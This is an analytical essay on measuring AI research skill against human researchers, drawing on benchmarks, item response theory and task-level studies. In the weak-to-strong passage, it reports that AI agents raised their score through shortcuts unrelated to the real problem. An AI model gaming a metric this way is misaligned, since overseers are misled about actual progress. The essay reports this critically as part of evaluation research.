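Zucker and Darby attributed the stars' extraordinary value partly to scarce knowledge. Few people could use the new genetic techniques at first, and the advantage lasted about 10 to 15 years. A star's lead can therefore shrink as other people learn the methods, even if the star's ability stays the same. The same could happen to an AI researcher whose value comes from knowing how to run very large training experiments.

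### Discoveries that someone else would have made

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that such multiple discoveries are the rule. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 of them, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more. He thought many discoveries with a single discoverer would also have been multiples if others hadn't given up once they saw the result in print.

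The list can't establish how common multiples are, because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody else was close to making. But a simple model shows why they matter. Suppose 100 median researchers and one star work on the same problem, and the star is ten times as likely as any one of the others to solve it in a given month. Over many such problems, the star would get credit for one in 11. If someone solves each problem after ten months on average, the average without the star would be 11 months. If new problems become solvable only now and then, the field would still make every discovery without the star, but a month later on average.

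In this model, the star is credited with 9% of all discoveries, but removing the star delays each discovery by only a month. Removing ten median researchers causes the same delay, so the star is still worth ten of them. Simultaneous discovery makes everyone more replaceable, including the median researcher, so it does not shrink the ratio between the two.

The model assumes that solvable problems are limited and that everyone works on the same ones. If solvable problems are plentiful, people who would have duplicated the star's work can move on to the next problem, and the star then does add about a tenth to the number of discoveries. The choice of problems matters too. A star who mostly solves problems that many others are also working on is worth less than the credit suggests, but one who chooses problems that nobody else would have tried for 20 years may be worth far more than ten median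 researchers, even with a modest publication list. These two kinds of star differ in research taste, and neither paper counts nor citation counts distinguish them.

Merton thought that great scientists were important even though others often made the same discoveries independently. By his own account, Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made, about 30 people in all. Each discovery could have been made without Kelvin, but it took about 30 scientists to make all the discoveries that he made by himself. Merton therefore described a genius as equivalent to a considerable number of other scientists. These 30 weren't median researchers, however, and included Hermann von Helmholtz and George Stokes.

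### The Ortega hypothesis

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), by contrast, the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of mediocre people, who could do useful research in a narrow specialty by following established methods. If he was right, a few stars get the credit for progress that came largely from thousands of ordinary scientists.

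Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by looking at whose work physicists cite. If science depended on ordinary researchers, important papers should often cite them. The Coles found that citations went mainly to a small elite, even in papers by less prominent physicists. They suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists. Both studies of star deaths cite this work as part of their justification for focusing on the elite.

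The Coles' work is good evidence against the strongest form of Ortega's claim, that advances rest mostly on a mass of routine papers. It is much weaker support for cutting the number of scientists, because citations measure credited output, and credit may not match contribution. A physicist may cite a famous review but not the 20 sets of measurements it relies on. Ordinary scientists also check results, teach, and maintain instruments, often without being cited for that work.

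Nobody has run a direct test, which would remove many ordinary scientists and leave the stars in place. The newcomers who entered the dead stars' fields are a reason for caution about cutting the profession to its current elite. They wrote many highly cited papers on subjects where few of them had published before, and anyone making such a cut would have had to guess in advance who they were. Azoulay and colleagues add that the "scientific journeymen of today" may become tomorrow's stars.

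### What a company-level gap measures

People answering Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey question about a company full of top researchers have to start from what they have seen the best researcher do. That includes helping others, attracting recruits and perhaps making discoveries that a colleague would have made a month later. They then have to imagine a company where much of this no longer applies. For example, a star can't improve a company by attracting better recruits if everyone there is already as good as the star.

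A manager who saw one of the star life scientists leave might put the loss at the output of about four average co-authors, 1.6 for the star's own papers and 2.5 for the effect on other people. But the 2.5 comes from dozens of people each learning something from one unusual colleague. If everyone in the group were like the star, they might have much less to learn from each other, and the group might produce only 1.6 times as much as before. It could also produce more than four times as much if stars make especially good use of each other's ideas. AI 2027's rule squares this ratio, so the SIAR is even more uncertain.

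The gap between researchers at a company therefore depends partly on the company. The same person would have a smaller lead where colleagues worked on unrelated problems or where nobody took their advice. An AI with the same skills might affect other researchers more or less than that person does, depending on how many it worked with and whether they could follow its reasoning.

A researcher's value to their company can also differ from their value to the field. If a rival would have found the same training method three months later, the researcher who found it first sped up AI progress by at most three months. For a company in a close race, those three months may be worth billions. In that case, employees who judge a colleague by what the company would lose will overestimate how much the colleague speeds up the whole field, though their estimate may be right for forecasting which company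 is ahead.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI companies. Azoulay and colleagues called it an open question whether their results apply to industrial research, and they expected insiders to take over from a lost star where research needs expensive equipment. Large training experiments need expensive chips, which belong to the company, so an outsider with a better idea for one can't simply move into the field and publish.

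## Whether one number can describe research skill

Suppose a company rates a top scientist and an AI on research taste and engineering. The scientist has excellent taste but has hardly programmed for ten years. The AI is a superb programmer but chooses poor experiments. To give each a single score, the company has to decide how much taste counts relative to engineering.

| | Taste | Engineering | Taste counts 80% | Taste counts 50% | Taste counts 20% |
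|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scientist | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Median researcher | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AI | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

At 80%, the scientist comes first and the AI last. At 20%, the order is the exact reverse, although nobody's skills have changed.

The doubled gap is even more sensitive to the weights. If taste counts 45%, the AI leads the scientist by as much as the scientist leads the median researcher. At 42%, it leads by twice as much, which qualifies it as a SIAR, and at 40% it leads by 3.5 times as much. Any choice of weights would be hard to justify to within five percentage points.

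Taking an average also assumes that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. If the skills instead multiply, as in Shockley's model of publishing, and both count equally, the AI drops from joint first to last, scoring 4.5 against the median researcher's 5.0 and the scientist's 5.2.

The weights don't affect the order when one competitor *dominates* another, which means being at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Suppose a later AI scores 10 on both taste and engineering, and a more practical scientist scores 9 on taste and 6 on engineering. The AI is ahead whatever the weights. But its lead over the scientist in taste is only a quarter of the scientist's lead over the median researcher, while its lead in engineering is four times the scientist's. It therefore counts as a SIAR only if taste has no more than about 22% of the weight. Dominance is enough to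 call an AI better than the best researcher, but its lead is at least twice the best researcher's lead over the median under all weights only if that is true in every skill.

Real AI models also change rank when the tasks change. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. With more results and a new scoring method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the probability that Astra is the more capable model at 99% in *The Epoch Brief*. That figure accounts for uncertainty about each model's place on the index, but a company that only wants a model for programming might still do better with Fable.

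Two rankings of the next versions also disagreed. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, even though they thought the model was bad at software engineering. Their 206 test tasks come from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out other fields, such as government and real estate.

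### What human abilities have in common

If people who are good at one task are usually good at the others, the choice of weights makes little difference. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every collection of mental tests. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and concluded that there is a general factor, with several broad abilities such as memory and speed below it and many narrow ones below those.

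Researchers find such factors with factor analysis or a similar method, principal component analysis. They give many people many tests, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, this sum accounts for 46% of the variation.

A large first component can appear without a general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many unrelated abilities can produce the same pattern if each test draws on many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities and each test uses a random half. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities and correlate at about 0.5, and the first component of ten such tests accounts for 55% of the variation.

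Whatever its cause, a component that accounts for half the variation in test scores leaves much of the difference between people unexplained. If scores are normally distributed, the person who scores higher on the component also does better on a typical test in only about 75% of pairs. When two people have similar component scores, the component predicts which of them will do better on that test only slightly more accurately than chance.

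A general factor in the whole population can also disappear among the people a company hires. Suppose taste and engineering correlate at 0.5 among all AI researchers, and a company hires the 1% with the highest sum of the two. Among its staff, the correlation is about −0.55, because researchers with modest taste were hired only if they were outstanding at engineering. The SIAR definition compares the median and top researchers of one company, and a single number is likely to work worst within such a selected group.

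Scientists specialise in different research tasks. *Task Specialization across Research Careers* (Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues, 2020) estimated the contributions of 222,925 scientists over their careers, using statements of who did what on papers in the PLOS journals. It found three typical profiles: leaders, who did much of the designing and writing; specialised researchers, who did most of the hands-on experiments; and supporting researchers, who made smaller contributions. The specialised profile was common early on but did not appear among late-career scientists. This isn't direct evidence about skill, since a laboratory head may stop doing experiments for lack of time. But it means that "the best researcher" could refer to the best leader or the best experimenter, who may be different people.

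AI research has at least as many parts. Epoch AI divided it into six categories and more than 60 tasks, such as watching training runs for faults and keeping large clusters of chips working. It rated how far current AIs automate each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Averaging these ratings into a single measure of progress is a problem because they are ordinal, and because the average would depend on how finely the list divides the work. If 30 tasks that need judgement are at 2 and 30 coding tasks are at 4, the average is 3. Splitting every judgement task into two lowers the average to 2.7 without any change in what AIs can do.

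Epoch AI split tasks when it thought their parts would be automated at very different times, and it split work that requires taste into especially small parts because people disagree about it. This is a sensible way to track automation, but it doesn't establish how much weight each task should have in a single score. The right weights may also differ for AIs, since they might not need to write each other memos.

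### How Epoch AI turns benchmarks into one score

Exam designers have long faced a similar problem when students sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With *a* = 1, it is 73% for a student one unit higher and 88% for a student two units higher.

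*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to AIs, treating models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. But many benchmarks have models in common, so two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that took both tests. The data contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

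The fit to the scores stays the same if a constant is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all multiplied by a constant and the slopes are adjusted to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach, but Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on that index in November 2026.

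The method assumes that one number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues wrote that this is "of course not the case" but wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It did fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But its errors had a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken.

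Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. The first component accounted for about half the variance, much as in human tests, and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at using computers and carrying out long tasks, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because this pattern resembled Anthropic's Claude models, and the five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's.

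Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one and the scores rise together. This is close to Thomson's objection, except that companies' choices, rather than chance, produce the correlation. "Claudiness" is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

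Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, a model that gets better at programming should gain research taste too. If the contingent one is right, taste may lag until someone finds a way to train it, however high the index goes.

Correlations between the benchmarks leave a similar amount unexplained. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. At a correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks rank roughly one in four pairs of models in opposite orders. This figure overstates the agreement among the best current models, because the data span several years and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

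### Does a good fit prove that there is a quantity?

Suppose one model scores 88% on a benchmark and another 27%. With a slope of 1, the formula places them two units above and one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, three units apart. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that these distances come from the assumed curve. Other curves fit the scores about as well and give different distances. If each benchmark may have a differently shaped rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

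*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concedes that using another standard curve would change the overall picture of AI progress very little. The more serious problem is how to convert benchmark performance into capability. Ho and colleagues found that each additional unit on their scale multiplies a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, by about 40. Steady progress on their scale is therefore exponential growth in hours. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about five points higher than Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index. According to the essay, if capability were proportional to time horizon, that improvement would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

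In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), the psychologist Joel Michell made the broader objection that psychologists assign numbers to abilities without first testing whether abilities are quantities at all. He argued that a model's good fit is no substitute for such a test. He later pointed out a paradox in item response theory, which infers the distances between people's abilities from the inconsistency of their answers. If students became perfectly consistent, solving every problem below their level and none above it, the data would be much cleaner, but we could tell only who was ahead, not how far apart any two students were.

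One reply to Michell's objection comes from *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), in which Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that order alone can provide evidence of a quantity when two things combine to produce a result, as a researcher's ability and a problem's easiness do. Three researchers and three problems can illustrate one of the conditions the order must meet. Suppose Anna does better on problem 2 than Ben does on problem 1, and Ben does better on problem 3 than Carla does on problem 2. If ability and easiness simply add up, Anna must do better on problem 3 than Carla does on problem 1. Real results could violate this, so the condition can be tested. If all such conditions hold, each researcher and each problem can be given a number so that the sums reproduce the whole order, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

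Defenders of item response theory argue that its simplest version, in which all questions have the same slope, is a form of conjoint measurement with chance added. Epoch AI's version, however, lets slopes vary. If two benchmarks have difficulty 0 and slopes of 1 and 3, a model with ability −1 scores 27% on the first and 5% on the second, while a model with ability +1 scores 73% and 95%. Which benchmark is easier depends on the model, so scores do not depend simply on the sum of ability and easiness.

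Even data that passed every test would not tell us what it means for a gap in skill to double. If we can reproduce an order by adding numbers, we can also reproduce it by multiplying their exponentials. Conjoint measurement can answer Michell's objection, but the forecasters still have to choose whether to measure gaps as differences or as ratios.

### Ratings from direct comparisons

One could avoid tests altogether and compare researchers in pairs, for example by asking experts which of two projects is better. The Elo system, which chess players use, turns such results into ratings. If A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of A against B is

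1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

Elo ratings use the curve from item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Elo works well for chess, even far above human level, because chess players mostly care about who wins.

With ratings of this kind, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Comparisons of research may not follow this rule. Suppose judges compare three projects on originality, rigour and usefulness, and prefer whichever is better on two of the three. From best to worst, the projects rank A, B, C on originality; B, C, A on rigour; and C, A, B on usefulness. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each judgement is reasonable, but no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

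The ratings will also depend on who else takes part. Suppose project A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 80% of their comparisons. If all three meet equally often, they get the same Elo rating. If ten near-copies of B take part, A's rating rises to about 350 points above C's. That gap implies that A should beat C 88% of the time, but A actually loses to C 80% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) warned of this problem in comparisons between AIs, which are very easy to copy. No one knows how often such cycles occur in research. They should be rare when one researcher is far better than another at everything, but those are also the cases where using a single number is least disputed.

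### A score over all possible tasks

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined the intelligence of an agent *π* as

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments count most. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much.

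Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. Translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for very long programs. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on program length, so a difference of 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

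Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, with a suitable reference machine, any agent a computer could run can score as close as we like to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Most people would reject such contrived machines, but they would still need a reason to prefer a particular one. The measure therefore still depends on a choice of weights, like the one that changed the order of the scientist and the AI, but the choice of programming language now sets those weights.

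### Adding people to the AI scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the Rosetta scale easier to interpret by adding groups of people as if they were AI models. It collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and got these positions:

| Group or model | Position |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
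| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

Newer models are well ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' results and are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's index. One unit is therefore about 24 points. By this rough conversion, Claude Fable 5.2 is at about 3.8, far above the committee but below the top performers. The lab had projected that AIs would reach the top performers' level in October 2027.

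Progress is even clearer on individual tests. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, teams of experts and exceptional students together solved 35% of the problems they were given in four and a half hours. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier.

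The top performers' position of 4.53 is poorly supported because it comes from just two scores. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90% on a set of competition problems, and the top player got 90% on GeoBench. Leading AIs had already passed 90% on those competition problems by 2025, so the medallist's score can hardly explain a position far above GPT-5. The position is therefore probably due mostly to the GeoBench score, which measures skill at working out where photographs were taken.

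The SIAR mark is set by doubling the gap between the median and top researchers, so it depends heavily on who represents them. If the domain expert is the median researcher and the top performer is the top one, the mark is at 8.5, about eight years beyond Fable 5.2 at the index's recent growth of 14 points a year. If the committee is the top instead, the mark is at 3.8, which Fable 5.2 has already reached. Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

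The lab got a sensible order of human groups only by leaving out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual reasoning that people find easy. When it included them, the average human scored above the domain experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken those easy tests, while the experts had taken hard science exams. The scale rates a task's difficulty mainly by how AIs perform on it, so a task that AIs fail counts as hard even if almost any adult can do it.

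A shared scale needs what psychologists call *measurement invariance*, meaning that test-takers with the same ability are equally likely to answer each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A maths exam in Spanish lacks measurement invariance if half the students speak only English. Suppose people solve 95% of a set of visual puzzles and 22% of a science exam, while an AI solves 30% of the puzzles and 90% of the exam. In the simplest version of item response theory, the difference in ability between two test-takers equals the difference between the logarithms of their odds of success, and it should be the same on every test. But people are 3.8 units ahead on the puzzles and the AI is 3.5 units ahead on the exam, so no pair of ability scores can fit both results. Giving each test its own slope, which sets how strongly ability affects the odds of success, would change the sizes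 of the leads but not who is ahead.

The general factor among people and the large first component among AIs do not show that both groups fit on one scale, because a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. People who know a lot of chemistry can usually also do it, since both take years of study and practice. An AI can learn the textbooks in training without ever having run a reaction. AIs also differ from each other largely because of training compute and release date, which have no counterpart in the differences between people. One factor can therefore describe people well and another can describe AIs well, even if the two factors are not the same ability.

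The gap may also close on one kind of task but not another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games designed to be easy for people and hard for AIs. Older comparisons therefore exaggerate how badly AIs do on such puzzles. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe leading models that were good at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Those last two skills are a large part of research taste, and few of the benchmarks behind the index test them.

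## How AI systems compare with human researchers, task by task

We can compare an AI with people on a single research task without deciding how much that task should count towards overall research skill. But to place the AI below the median researcher, above the top one or somewhere in between, we need to know who the people were, what counted as success and who judged it.

In an early comparison, whether AIs or human experts did better depended on how much time they had. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, in which AIs and more than 60 human experts worked on the same seven machine-learning problems. With two hours per problem, the best AIs scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the AIs. Those AIs are long out of date, but time limits still affect many of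 the newer comparisons.

### Making code run faster

Anthropic tests every model it releases on the same task. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The goal is fixed, and the score is the measured speedup. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

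Opus 4 was slightly behind the human result, and Mythos Preview was far ahead of it. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's result superhuman. But the comparison includes only one human result, so we can't tell how much better the same person would do with more time, or how well a more skilled person would do.

We can roughly estimate how long the skilled researcher would take to reach a 52-fold speedup by counting doublings. Fourfold is two doublings, and 52-fold is about 5.7. If every doubling took equally long, the researcher would need 11 to 23 hours. If each took twice as long as the one before, the total would be 68 to 136 hours. Extrapolating from Prechelt's programming experiments with a lognormal curve suggests that the best of 1,000 programmers is up to 6.4 times as fast as the median. If the skilled researcher is a median one, a top researcher that fast would need about 2 to 21 hours.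 Mythos Preview is therefore clearly above the median researcher at this task and probably above the top one over a normal working day, though nobody has tested a top researcher on it.

### Tasks that researchers hand over

Everyday assignments at AI companies are less tidy. In September 2026, OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a follow-up in November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish such work without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

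| Work | Finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours, March | 23% |
| Tasks of two to four hours, October | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours, March | 13% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models, August to October | 25% |

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

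No one recorded how often researchers fail at these tasks. If the median researcher finishes nine out of ten, the agents are below the median in reliability, even at monitoring. The trend is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers give better agents harder work, but overstate it if they have learned not to assign tasks the agents have no chance of finishing.

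Failures also compound over a project with several tasks. If each success is independent, an agent with a 46% success rate would complete five such tasks in a row only 2% of the time, and at 79% it would do so 31% of the time. People prevent many of these failures by stepping in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention.

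Researchers still value the agents highly. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median OpenAI researcher would rather lose 40% of the team's headcount than its best coding agents. This answer reflects the combined value of all the agents a team can run, so the skill of any one agent could still be modest.

Anthropic reports much better results from its own staff's work with Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% half a year earlier. In one case, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Because Claude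 was graded by a copy of itself and the two companies' tasks differ, we can't conclude that it was twice as reliable as OpenAI's agents.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI companies' internal data contradict the benchmarks. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months. Naam extends them with newer benchmark scores and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026. OpenAI's internal figures give a horizon of about 12 minutes at 80% reliability, 1/133 as long, and Google's give about 9 minutes. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks' use of clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade.

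However, the 12-minute figure depends heavily on the 80% standard. Suppose we fit a logistic curve, as in item response theory, to OpenAI's two October rates, assuming the tasks are three and six hours long. The horizon is then about 17 minutes at 80% reliability but 2.4 hours at 50%. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. If 15% were, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 35 minutes. This adjustment narrows the gap but leaves most of it, so benchmark horizons are a poor guide to where an AI stands among a company's researchers.

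### Open projects with a score

A larger test of research skill is to give an AI a problem with no known solution and let it work for days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did this with a problem in AI safety, where a weak AI model has to teach a stronger one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

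PGR = (*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*),

where the ceiling is what the student achieves when it learns from correct answers instead. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 gets just under 65% right, and one with 0.97 gets over 79%.

Two members of a research team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and scored 0.23 on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They succeeded with some directions that the team had expected to fail, which suggests that they didn't merely carry out human ideas faster.

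The humans, though, only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked about 112 hours, against 800 for the agents. People also gave each agent its own starting direction. When the agents chose their own, they converged on a few ideas and made slower progress.

Agents could also raise the score without solving the underlying problem. On a mathematics version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On a programming version, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be correct. Neither trick has anything to do with weak teachers, so Wen and colleagues had the agents do their main work on the chat task, which was harder to cheat on. The best method from the chat task also worked on mathematics and programming, while another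 failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly.

The agents were clearly better than these two researchers at raising the score, but the ratio of 97 to 23 is not a ratio of skill. We also don't know whether the two researchers are nearer the median or the top of their profession.

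In August 2026 Anthropic published a study with more human participants. Claude tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, by searching the literature, proposing training methods, testing them and trying again. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark result it closed, which for Claude was between 26% and 96%. The comparison group of 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods, but could not test and revise them.

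On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, more than four times the 20% average of six experienced researchers. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. If that means 1.2 times the score, and both comparisons use the same benchmarks, the best researcher would have closed about 70% of the gap and the other five about 10% on average.

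The best person had one attempt, while Claude made more than 150 in one of its runs. Even if an agent learned nothing between attempts, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above its average attempt. A top researcher who could revise proposals might well overtake Claude. Anthropic prefers to see the result as support for having Claude find promising methods for people to refine.

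The new methods transferred better than the earlier one, and they also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, using only about 2,000 training examples. The released model, after Anthropic's usual alignment training, had closed 72%. The work gave little evidence of originality, since 98% of the agents' proposals for flattery used the same published technique, which they improved over many rounds.

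### Choosing the next step

In all these projects, people chose the problem and how to score the results. Anthropic tested a smaller choice, which step to take next, using 129 sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers investigated problems such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave several Claude models the work up to the detour and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

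Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 42 to 60% and 56 to 72%.

The improvement between models is the more useful result, because every comparison with researchers used a decision where the researcher took a detour. Suppose researchers make 1,000 decisions and take a detour in 100 of them. The AI would do better in 64 of those and worse in 36, a net gain of 28. It would lose that gain if it also did worse in 28 of the other 900 decisions and better in none. Nobody has measured the AI on decisions without detours, so it could be above or below the median researcher overall. Anthropic acknowledges this and describes the researcher's choice as a yardstick for comparing models over time.

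METR's newer tests require judgement over a larger piece of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

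METR designs evaluations as its daily work, so its median researcher must produce a useful one at least occasionally. The AIs were below that median on this task, though METR's researchers are a specialised group.

### Judging research ideas

Evaluating research proposals takes less time than carrying out a project, so researchers can test this skill on many examples. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The right answer was the proposal an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 got 60% right, and the other models scored close to chance. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

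Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from a researcher in the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. Agreement was 77%, and it was 83% when they used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

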